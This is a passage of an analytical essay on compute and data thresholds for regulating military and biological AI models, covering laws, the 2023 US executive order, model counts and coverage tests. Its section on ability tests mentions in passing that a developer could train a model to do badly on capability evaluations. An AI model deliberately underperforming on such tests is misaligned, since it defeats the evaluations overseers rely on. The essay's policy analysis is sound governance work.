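# Domain-specific compute and data thresholds for training military AI models

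## What a training threshold is and what a domain threshold adds

A training threshold is a limit, usually a number of arithmetic operations, above which a developer must report the training of an AI model or may not train it at all. The European Union, California and New York have each put such a threshold into law since 2024. All three laws are meant to cover the largest general-purpose models, which are trained on broad data and can do many kinds of task.

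A domain threshold is a training threshold that applies only to models for one field, and it is normally lower than a general one. The best-known example is in a US executive order of 2023, no longer in force, which set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on DNA, RNA or protein sequences at a thousandth of the threshold for models in general. No domain threshold exists for military models. A few treaty proposals would have states agree to limit training. Whether such a limit could single out models for, say, breaking into an adversary's networks depends on technical questions, beginning with what the threshold measures.

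### Training and its arithmetic

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called an architecture. When training starts, the parameters are more or less random. The computer gives the model a piece of data with something missing, for instance a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and the model predicts the missing part. The computer then compares the prediction with the right answer and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this with more data, trillions of words for a large language model, and the model's skill comes from these adjustments rather than from rules written by hand.

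*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a study of how US and EU regulators use such thresholds, defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and is often called a FLOP (floating-point operation). Training compute is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. The paper gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (19 followed by 19 zeros) in a week. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives the training compute.

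That method starts from the hardware. The other starts from the design of the model, and for language models engineers usually use a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller terms. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the parameters in use.

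Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations. At the A100's rated speed, that is about 32,000 chip-weeks, for example 3,200 chips working for ten weeks. In practice chips run well below their rated speed, so the developer would need perhaps two or three times as many chips to finish in ten weeks.

The example shows why regulators like this measure. A developer chooses N and D before training begins, so it can estimate the compute in advance. Heim and Koessler point out that developers have to make this estimate anyway, since a leading model can tie up tens of thousands of chips and a company will want to know the cost. The operations also have to happen on physical chips, which someone has to buy and house. A firm that rents out chips can tell how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's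 data or the design of the model. This privacy ought to matter even more between states than between a company and its regulator, because no defence ministry will readily let a rival read its training data.

Training compute is a less certain guide to how dangerous a model is. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its guesses are. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year, so models trained at a fixed threshold become more capable over time. However, compute is hard to game. A developer can stay under a compute threshold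 by training with less compute, but with the same methods this produces a weaker model, whereas a threshold based on a test score would give developers a reason to do badly on the test.

### The general thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of the three current thresholds. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in its online edition of the Act as of 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model in the worked example would fall a little short. A model above the threshold counts as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission from when the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that the model poses no such risk. If the Commission rejects the argument,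 the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data) by the developer. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

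The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it in 2026 to bring it closer to the Californian law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Assembly's text of the amendment uses the same 10^26 threshold and counting method as the Californian law. At the federal level, the United States has only proposals. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also set its threshold at 10^26, and its July text would allow the regulator to raise that number but not lower it.

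Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. These 2024 figures cover only chip rental, and Heim and Koessler describe their assumption about prices as rather optimistic.

### Reporting thresholds, caps and who is bound

These laws set reporting thresholds. Above the threshold, a developer has to declare the training and take on some further duties, but none of the laws forbids training a model, however large. New York comes closest to a prohibition, because the Assembly's text bars a large developer from developing or operating a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer can meet this requirement by filing the statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs.

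A cap is a threshold above which training is forbidden. It needs a better measure of risk than a reporting threshold does. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has done some unnecessary paperwork, and the regulator can examine the model and let it go. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work this way, as a first filter before closer tests. They compare them to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before starting a full risk assessment. A cap relies on the number alone, with no second stage. Because the number is a crude guide to risk, a cap will sometimes forbid harmless models and allow dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler conclude that, other things being equal, a stricter rule should have a higher threshold.

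A threshold agreed between two rival states would also have no regulator to enforce it, whereas California can take a company to court for up to $1 million per violation. Each state would make a declaration, a formal statement of what it trained and with how much compute, and the other state or an inspectorate would have to check it. States would probably try harder to cheat than companies, because hiding a training run may give a state a military advantage, while a company avoids some trouble and risks a fine.

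The existing laws avoid this problem because they leave military models out. Article 2(3) of AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archive copy of the original law, excludes AI systems that someone markets or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells one general-purpose model to hospitals and to an army still has to notify the Commission about it. The exclusion refers to systems, and whether it also covers the models inside them is debatable. This probably makes little difference, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a model is placed on the EU market, and a ministry that trains a model for its own forces does not place it on the market.

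The American laws have much the same effect by different means. New York's definition of a "person" includes companies, partnerships and other nongovernmental bodies, so a government agency is not a developer under the Act. Both states exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. More important for specialised models, both laws cover only models "trained on a broad data set" and designed for general use, so a model trained only on radar returns would fall outside them at any size.

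### The case for a domain threshold

Even if a treaty removed all these exclusions and applied a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations to armed forces, it could miss the models that worry people most. General thresholds are based on models trained on many subjects, and a model that has to do only one thing may need far less compute. For example, the formula gives 2.1 × 10^22 operations for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens of computer code. That is nearly 500 times below the EU's threshold and nearly 5,000 times below California's. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, the training run would cost about $15,000. Whether a model of that size would be dangerous is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from field to field. If it were dangerous, no general threshold now in law would cover it, and lowering the general threshold far enough to do so would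 also cover a great many harmless models. A domain threshold is meant to avoid this by applying the low number only where the subject matter justifies it.

Three military domains are the obvious candidates:

- Cyber-offence: the model finds flaws in software and writes the code that uses them to break into a network or damage it.
- Targeting: the model picks out vehicles, buildings or people in images and other sensor data, and may rank them as things to attack.
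- Intelligence analysis: the model sorts, translates and connects large volumes of intercepted messages, images and documents, and reports what it finds to an analyst.

Heim and Koessler set two conditions for a threshold in any specialised field. More compute must mean more risk in that field, and the number of actors above the threshold must stay small enough to oversee. They were unsure whether biology met these conditions. The second looks easier to meet between states, since a treaty has a limited number of parties and each would be responsible for the laboratories on its territory. But a low threshold would cover training runs small enough to hide. The small code model above needs about 110 A100 chips for a week at full speed, and a data centre with tens of thousands of chips could run that job alongside its ordinary work without anyone outside noticing.

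Counting operations is attractive partly because it requires no knowledge of the training data. A domain threshold gives up some of that advantage, because the same 2.1 × 10^22 operations would be lawful for a model trained on weather records and unlawful for one trained on software flaws. Since nobody can distinguish the two models from a count of chips and hours, someone has to inspect the data or trust a statement about it.

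The other difficulty is where to set the threshold. It has to be low to catch specialised models, which are small, but a ban based on a crude measure needs a high threshold to avoid catching harmless ones. This conflict is manageable for a reporting threshold, because a harmless model above it requires little more than a form. It is much harder to resolve for a cap, and a state that thinks the cap would ban its own harmless or defensive models has a good reason not to sign.

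## The 2023 biological threshold and what became of it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(b) applies reporting duties to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). The order does not define "primarily", so a developer with mixed training data could argue about which threshold applied.

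A training run of 10^23 operations is small. A hundred A100 chips could finish it in a little over five weeks at their rated speed, or in about three months at realistic speeds. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, renting the chips would cost about $70,000. A university laboratory with a good grant can afford that, but could hardly afford the $70 million needed for a run of 10^26 operations.

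### What developers had to report

Companies that were developing a covered model, or had shown an intent to develop one, had to tell the federal government about any current or planned training and how they protected it against tampering. They also had to report who owned and held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Until the federal standards agency, NIST, published guidance on such tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influencing events and self-replication. Most of these topics suit a language model. A model that completes protein sequences cannot write a software exploit, so only the biological weapons tests would have had much relevance for a biological developer.

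A separate clause required the owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second to report their clusters' location and power. That figure fits the general threshold well, because such a cluster would need about twelve days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. It would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 in 17 minutes, so a biological developer did not need a reportable cluster. The 768 A100 chips that trained the first biological model known to exceed 10^23 had about one four-hundredth of the reportable capacity. The cluster reports therefore could not have helped the government notice a biological developer who did not report its work.

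Section 4.2 set a threshold for reporting training runs, but it did not cap their size or allow the government to stop them. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) that companies did not need approval before releasing a model, and that the order left open what would happen if the government found a company's safety measures inadequate.

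The order also left unclear whether specialized biological models had to be reported. The reporting duty applied to developers of "potential dual-use foundation models", which the order defines as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that are useful in a wide range of contexts. A protein model with 7 billion parameters could exceed 10^23 operations and still not meet most of that definition. The clause that sets the thresholds refers to "any model", so the drafters presumably meant to include it, but a company could have cited the definition to argue that it did not have to report.

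### The Commerce Department and the revocation

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. The two thresholds applied only until the Secretary defined those conditions.

According to Scharre, officials said they chose the higher threshold, 10^26, to cover future systems and leave out existing ones. They do not appear to have explained 10^23 in public, and neither Section 4.2 nor the rule that Commerce later proposed gives a reason for it. The explanation for 10^26 does not apply to 10^23, because a Chinese protein model had passed 10^23 several months before the President signed the order.

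Tim Fist, also at CNAS, read the lower number as an attempt to cover narrow biological models, which Fist considered a fairly clear way for someone to do a lot of harm with AI in the near term. Fist's example was a drug-discovery system that researchers had run "in reverse" to find harmful substances. The example supports the worry about harm, but the lower number would probably not have applied to such a system, because a model that designs small drug molecules learns mainly from chemical structures, not biological sequences. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, welcomed the order's biological provisions but called the effect of AI on biological risk "still unclear".

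Commerce acted on the general threshold first. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed a rule to replace the one-off survey with quarterly reporting (Federal Register, 2024). Developers would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months, and answer its questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

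The proposal mentions the biological threshold only once, to note that models above 10^23 "will be addressed in a separate survey". The draft regulation refers only to 10^26, so even if Commerce had adopted it, developers of biological models below that threshold would not have had to file quarterly reports on them.

Commerce does not appear to have issued the separate survey. Its rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after the 10^23 threshold had applied for just under fifteen months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how governments could monitor AI chips, also records the revocation. Companies' answers to Commerce are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell from official records whether any developer reported a biological model in that time.

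In the same month, a few days before the change of administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) announced export controls on certain laboratory instruments. According to BioProcess International's *Department of Commerce cracks down on biotechnology exports*, the department was partly concerned that rivals could use data from these instruments to train AI for military purposes, possibly including biological weapons. The controls concern the supply of data and do not use a compute threshold.

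### The models above 10^23

Four models, counting two versions of one model separately, are known to have reached the threshold or fallen just short of it.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, China | 100 billion | about 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | EvolutionaryScale, United States | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 |
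| Evo 2, larger version (2025) | Arc Institute and partners, United States | 40 billion | about 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |
| Evo 2, smaller version (2025) | Arc Institute and partners, United States | 7 billion | about 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 |

The figure for xTrimoPGLM-100B comes from *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how developers train AI. The formula from the previous section gives the same figure for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion protein tokens, as this one was.

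ESM3 predicts the missing parts of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and scientists can use it to design new proteins. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' page on the model, says that training the largest version took more than 10^24 operations. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, a 2026 study by Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues of how EU law treats the model, gives the more exact figure for the largest version, 1.07 × 10^24, but mistakenly attributes it to the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters. By the formula, training the smallest version on one pass over the 771 billion tokens of data would take about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, so it would need about fifteen passes to reach 10^23. The threshold therefore very probably covered the largest version, which EvolutionaryScale kept behind a controlled interface, but not the smallest, which anybody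 can download.

Evo 2 is a model of DNA. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a 40-billion-parameter version trained on 9.3 trillion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter version trained on 2.4 trillion. The compute figures in the table are estimates from the formula. The estimate for the larger version agrees with Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, which puts its compute at about twice that of ESM3. The estimate for the smaller version is less than one per cent above the threshold. The formula is not nearly that precise, so Evo 2's developers could have argued that the smaller version was above or below the threshold.

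ESM3 is the only clear case of a model that an American company should have reported. A Chinese university and a Chinese company trained xTrimoPGLM-100B, and the order did not apply to them. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked, although it probably did much of the training while the order was in force.

No current general law has replaced the 2023 biological threshold. The Californian and New York laws cover only models trained on broad data. In the EU, Qureshi and colleagues find that ESM3 is excluded before the 10^25 threshold becomes relevant. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. ESM3 meets the first condition, but it generates proteins rather than language. The Act lets the Commission consider biological sequences as a type of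 input when it designates a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only if the model already counts as general-purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could read the Act differently.

### Epoch AI's counts

In its 2024 survey of nearly a hundred biological sequence models, Epoch AI found one above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of it. It also estimated that the compute used to train such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer training with a tenth of the threshold compute would cross the threshold in about a year.

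The growth turned out to be slower. A later Epoch AI analysis of 361 biology models, 163 of which had compute estimates, found that growth had slowed in about 2021. Since then, the compute used to train the largest protein language models had grown by a factor of about 3.7 a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. Compute for specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein, had grown more slowly still, and the largest of them used about a tenth as much as the largest protein language models.

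In 2026 Epoch AI published a much larger database of 1,196 biology AI models released since September 2024. It includes models of small molecules and frontier language models as well as sequence models, so its totals are not directly comparable with those of the 2024 survey. Training the few models with a compute estimate took between 10^17 and 10^24 operations. An A100 could perform 10^17 operations in about five minutes. Epoch AI estimates that a run at the upper end costs in the high millions of dollars, roughly ten times what Heim and Koessler's chip-rental prices imply, so the $70,000 estimate for a run at the threshold may well be too low.

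Only 3.2% of the models in the database have any documented safeguard against misuse, such as limits on who can use the model or the removal of dangerous sequences from its training data. More than half of the models with safeguards are frontier language models, and among all other models the share with a safeguard is 1.4%. A language model extracted most of the entries from published papers, although staff checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. A developer who took precautions without writing about them would count as having none.

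Epoch AI emphasizes compute less in this report than in its work on language models, partly because biological models vary so much in design that compute is hard to estimate. Epoch's other reason, which bears directly on the threshold, is that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and compute may matter even less for abilities that someone could misuse.

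### Arguments over the threshold

Supporters can point out that the rule required little. By the 2024 count, it covered about one model in a hundred, and a small office could have read every report. Companies also had to report planned training, which gave officials a chance to ask questions before the model existed. Early notice is valuable in this field because developers often publish their models, and nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it.

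The number of covered models would not have stayed small, because a fixed threshold covers more models every year as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts about 30 publicly available general models trained with more than 10^25 operations as of April 2025, and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. In biology, even at the slower growth rate of 3.7 times a year, a line of models trained with a tenth of the threshold compute would cross it in under two years. The order let the Secretary of Commerce revise the threshold, but raising it to limit paperwork would have exempted more capable models.

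A more serious objection is that compute is only loosely linked to danger. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes the same objection to the general thresholds. Asimov Press reports that Evo 2 took 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold, which would put AlphaFold, one of the most influential models in the field, at roughly 1.5 × 10^22 operations, well under the threshold. Evo 2 is well over the threshold but performs poorly on viruses that infect humans, because its developers left such viruses out of the training data.

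However, when versions of ESM3 from 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters were tested on difficult protein-design tasks, the larger versions solved more of them. So within one family of models, with similar data and methods, more compute seems to increase ability. Supporters can also argue that a reporting threshold is only a first filter, but this answers only half of the objection, because a dangerous model below the threshold gets no further review.

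Researchers disagree about how much danger there is to filter for. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call these judgements subjective. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk, and others who expect AI to help attackers considerably. If the sceptics are right, the reports would have wasted a small amount of time.

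A further complaint is that the reporting burden could have fallen on universities, which build most of the publicly documented models in biology, according to Epoch AI's 2026 database. Commerce's proposal defined "company" broadly enough to include academic institutions. The department expected its quarterly reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread over 15 respondents, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. This is little for a large technology company but a lot for a laboratory of ten people. In practice, few such laboratories would have had to report, because most models in the database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and companies are much more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI classes as notable. The burden on universities seems to me a weak reason to oppose the 2023 threshold, but a better reason to oppose a much lower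 one.

Open release is a separate problem because anyone can adapt a public base model with a small fraction of the original compute, and reporting to the government does not prevent this. About 23% of the models in the database have freely downloadable parameters and 58% have public code for running them, while fewer than 4% are available only through a controlled interface. Of the 1,196 models, 253 are fine-tuned versions of an earlier one, and 58 of those start from ESM-2, a predecessor of ESM3. A counterargument is that the report comes before the release, when officials can still ask the developer to test the model or withhold its parameters, although the order did not let them require either.

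The threshold also applied to the developers who were most likely to take precautions anyway. In Epoch AI's 2025 update on biology models, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards on fewer than 3% of the models but noted that the most capable ones tend to have more. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 removed some dangerous sequences from the training data for their open versions, though no threshold required them to. Most of the hundreds of small models without documented precautions were far below the 10^23 threshold.

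### From companies to states

Two governments could easily copy the form of the rule, since it consists of two numbers and a power to revise them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the order showed that a government can administer compute-based reporting, but that nobody has tested how accurate such reports are when developers want to deceive. The January 2024 survey supports the first claim for the general threshold. There is no comparable evidence for the biological threshold, because Commerce apparently never asked about it.

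Almost everything the public knows about biological models trained with more than 10^23 operations comes from their developers. The xTrimoPGLM-100B paper gives the number of chips and the dates of training. EvolutionaryScale advertised ESM3 as probably using more compute than any previous biological model, and the Arc Institute released Evo 2's code, data and parameters. Scientists and start-ups benefit from this publicity, but an armed force training a model to attack computer networks would not. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little insight even into drug companies' internal models.

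Commerce also had legal powers that no state has over another. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from American firms. Parties to a treaty would have to grant each other such powers. The law's purpose also makes the order an odd model for arms control. Commerce justified its reporting rule partly by the need to make advanced models available to the defence industry, and mentioned makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers that already used AI. The government wanted the information partly to help its armed forces adopt these models, whereas a military cap would require it to restrict those models.

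The order did not set a lower threshold for any military field. It named offensive cyber operations as a danger, but its clause on cyber-capable models used the general threshold of 10^26.

A treaty would also need to justify its threshold better. Commerce could leave 10^23 unexplained because American companies had to comply anyway and the Secretary could change it later. A rival government would ask why the threshold should not be 10^22. By Epoch AI's 2024 count, lowering it to 10^22 would increase the number of models covered from one to more than a dozen, and under a cap, laboratories would have to abandon every model covered.

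## Deciding which models the threshold covers

A domain threshold needs a rule for deciding which models belong to the domain. The 2023 order based this rule on training data, applying its lower threshold to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Drafters have used at least three other tests. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) bases coverage partly on what the developer designed the model to produce. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the type of output, such as text or images. The 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model depends partly on what the model can do.

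| Test | What a drafter must define | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of output | Which kinds of output count | Anyone who can run the finished model |
| Intended output | How closely the output must relate to the domain, and what counts as evidence of intent | Someone who can see plans and contracts and question staff |
| Measured ability | The tasks, the passing score and how hard the testers may try | Skilled testers who can run and adapt the finished model |
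| Share of training data | What counts as domain data, the unit of measurement and the percentage | Someone who can see the training data |

### Type of output

The Commission wanted a quick way to recognise general-purpose models, and thought it unfeasible to list every ability such a model should have. Its guidelines count a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and so can usually do many different tasks. The same method, which combines a compute threshold with a type of output, could also pick out models in a specialised field.

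This criterion can misclassify models, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets the criterion because it generates text, but the Commission would exclude it because it does only one narrow task. A model that doesn't meet the criterion can still count as general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it performs a wide range of distinct tasks well.

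Protein and DNA models appear to fail the criterion at any size. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, suggests two ways to bring them under the rules. The Commission could declare protein sequences a language, since the guidelines don't require the language to be human. Or it could use the exception for versatile models, on the grounds that ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. Calling proteins a language seems strained, because a protein model cannot use amino acids to hold a conversation or reason about anything else. The exception is more promising, but the guidelines list models that only simulate weather or physical systems as examples outside the rules, and the Commission could easily group protein models with them.

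The output test is easy to apply but does little to identify military models. The guidelines class computer code as text, so the test would not distinguish a model that writes attacks on networks from a programming assistant. It also would not distinguish a model that summarises intercepted messages from an ordinary chatbot. A targeting model might stand out more because it produces map coordinates or outlines of vehicles, but a model that counts cattle from the air produces similar output. A developer could also disguise the output, for example by training the model to produce numbers that a simple program then turns into text.

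### Intended output

A threshold based on a model's intended use can cover one model and exclude another that produces the same kind of text. S.5616, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, would have covered any model "designed to produce outputs relating to" cyber capabilities, nuclear development, radioactive materials, chemistry or biology. It would also have covered general-purpose models. Both kinds had to exceed 10^26 operations and be accessible to users in the United States. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

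S.5616 therefore named several domains without giving them a lower threshold. This was consistent with the senators' earlier plan. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, describes that plan as limited to the most advanced models, which nobody had yet developed. The clause on specialised models would have had little effect in biology, because even the larger version of Evo 2, which used the most compute of any model in the previous section's table, needed only about a forty-fifth of 10^26 operations.

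The wording would matter more if the threshold were lower. "Relating to" biology is broad enough to include a model that identifies garden plants. A narrower phrase, such as "designed to break into computer networks", would exclude that model but would also let a state describe its own model as defensive. That claim would often be hard to disprove, because defenders look for the same software flaws as attackers. Intent is also a poor guide to later use. The drug-discovery system that researchers ran in reverse to find harmful substances would have passed an honest test of intent, because it was built as a medical tool.

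Companies often say publicly which domain a model is built for. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes the model as "built to support research across biology", and a regulator could cite that as evidence that the model belongs to the biology domain. An armed force has less reason to publish such a description because it has no customers to attract. The inspectorate or rival state checking its declaration would have to rely on internal plans and interviews, which the declaring state could prepare with the inspection in mind.

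### Measured ability

States worry about what these models can do, so measuring their capabilities directly seems natural. The 2023 order, as published in the Federal Register, defined a dual-use foundation model as one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. One example was automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent such uses.

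Whoever drafts an ability test must decide how much modification counts as easy. An afternoon of fine-tuning probably counts and a month of work by a specialist team probably does not, but many cases fall between the two. Skilled testers can also elicit more of a model's abilities than unskilled ones, so two honest teams could reach different answers. For biological models, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of how AI could contribute to biological threats, finds that developers have no standard ability thresholds to test against.

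Ability tests can miss a dangerous model if the testers fail to draw out what it can do, or if the developer has trained it to do badly on the test. They can also flag a harmless model that answers exam questions well but would be of little help to an attacker. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a trade-off between how well a measure predicts risk and how much it costs, and suggests that thresholds combining compute with test results might do better than either alone. S.5616 went a small way in that direction by keeping the number but directing the Secretary of Commerce to recommend any changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do.

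Timing is a greater problem for a cap, which has to apply before training, when there is no model to test. A state could agree to test unfinished versions at intervals and stop training if one did too well, but by then it would have most of a dangerous model. Ability tests are better suited to the second stage of a reporting rule, after a simpler test has picked out the models to examine.

### Share of training data

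Training data exist before the model does, so a test based on data can apply at the planning stage. The test measures the domain share, the fraction of a model's training data that comes from the regulated field. Epoch AI reads "primarily" in the 2023 order as a domain share of more than half. The measured share depends on the unit used to count the data.

Unlike text, which divides fairly naturally into words, DNA is a continuous string of letters. *AI for Biologists* (2026), an introduction to such models, explains that developers can treat each letter as a token, cut the string into blocks of fixed length, or let a program learn which groups of letters to use. This choice can change the domain share of the same training data. Suppose a developer trains on 6 trillion DNA letters and 4 trillion tokens of text. If each letter is a token, the domain share is 60%. If each block of six letters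 is a token, there are only 1 trillion DNA tokens and the share falls to 20%.

Some models are already close to the line. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) lists DNAHLM, whose developers trained it on equal amounts of genomic data and text. In *SciReasoner* (2025), a model for several sciences, protein data make up 33% of the tokens, DNA 18% and RNA 16%. Together they make up about two-thirds, so the order's wording would probably cover the data mix. If a drafter wrote a separate rule for each kind of sequence, no single kind would reach half.

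A drafter also has to say whether the data used to train a model's existing components counts toward the threshold. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) describes connecting a small version of ESM3, a protein model, to a general language model. The researchers left ESM3 unchanged and trained only the connection and some added parameters in the language model. The combined system still benefits from all the protein data used to train ESM3, so a rule that counted only the data in the new run would understate how much biological data went into the system.

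### How a large model dilutes the domain share

Even if the definition is clear, a developer can train on a huge amount of biological data and keep its share of the total low by adding even more data of other kinds. Epoch AI identified this serious weakness of percentage thresholds in its 2024 survey.

Take a model trained with 10^25 operations on 10 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6 × N × D gives its size:

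N = 10^25 / (6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^11 parameters

Epoch AI estimates that the main public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences, averaging around 200 amino acids each. At one token per amino acid, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. If the developer includes all of them in the 10 trillion training tokens, they make up 14% of the training data, and nobody would call the model primarily biological. Its training compute is also well under the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations, so the developer would have had nothing to report.

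But training takes about the same number of operations for every token, whether it comes from a novel or a protein. So 14% of the operations, or 1.4 × 10^24, were for protein tokens. This is 14 times the biological threshold, and more than ESM3's entire training took.

Real training data can give an even lower share. Llama 3, a general language model from Meta, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *AI for Biologists*. Adding all of ESM3's data to that would give a domain share of just under 5%. The review warns that protein tokens and text tokens carry different amounts of information, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much biology the model would learn.

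A developer could also dilute the data on purpose. A laboratory that wanted to spend 2 × 10^23 operations on proteins could avoid the lower threshold by adding slightly more text than protein. This would slightly more than double its compute and cost about $140,000 extra at the prices Heim and Koessler assume. The text might make the model slightly worse at biology, but the cost would be trivial for a state. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence on whether AI increases biological risk, says that definitions based on a percentage of biological data "can be easily manipulated". With this method, a developer could spend almost 5 × 10^25 operations on biology, 500 times the lower threshold, and stay below both of the order's thresholds.

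Epoch AI's real example of the gap is Galactica, a language model for science. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, describe how they trained its largest version, with 120 billion parameters, on 450 billion tokens. By the formula, this took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, three times the biological threshold. The training data included protein and DNA sequences, but most of the tokens came from scientific papers, so the model would probably not have counted as primarily biological. (Its developers released it a year before the order in any case.)

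Galactica is a weaker example than it first appears. Of its 106 billion distinct training tokens, 0.6 billion came from a protein database and 0.1 billion from a genome database, together less than 1% of the total, and some of the protein entries are text descriptions. The developers used only about half a million of the 227 million proteins available, so that sequences would not crowd out ordinary language. They went through the data about four times. If they repeated all their sources equally often, they used about 2 × 10^21 operations to train on sequences, a fiftieth of the threshold.

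### Counting only the operations spent on the domain

The obvious repair is to ignore the share and count the operations spent on domain data. A drafter would write that the threshold applies when

6 × N × (number of domain tokens) > 10^23

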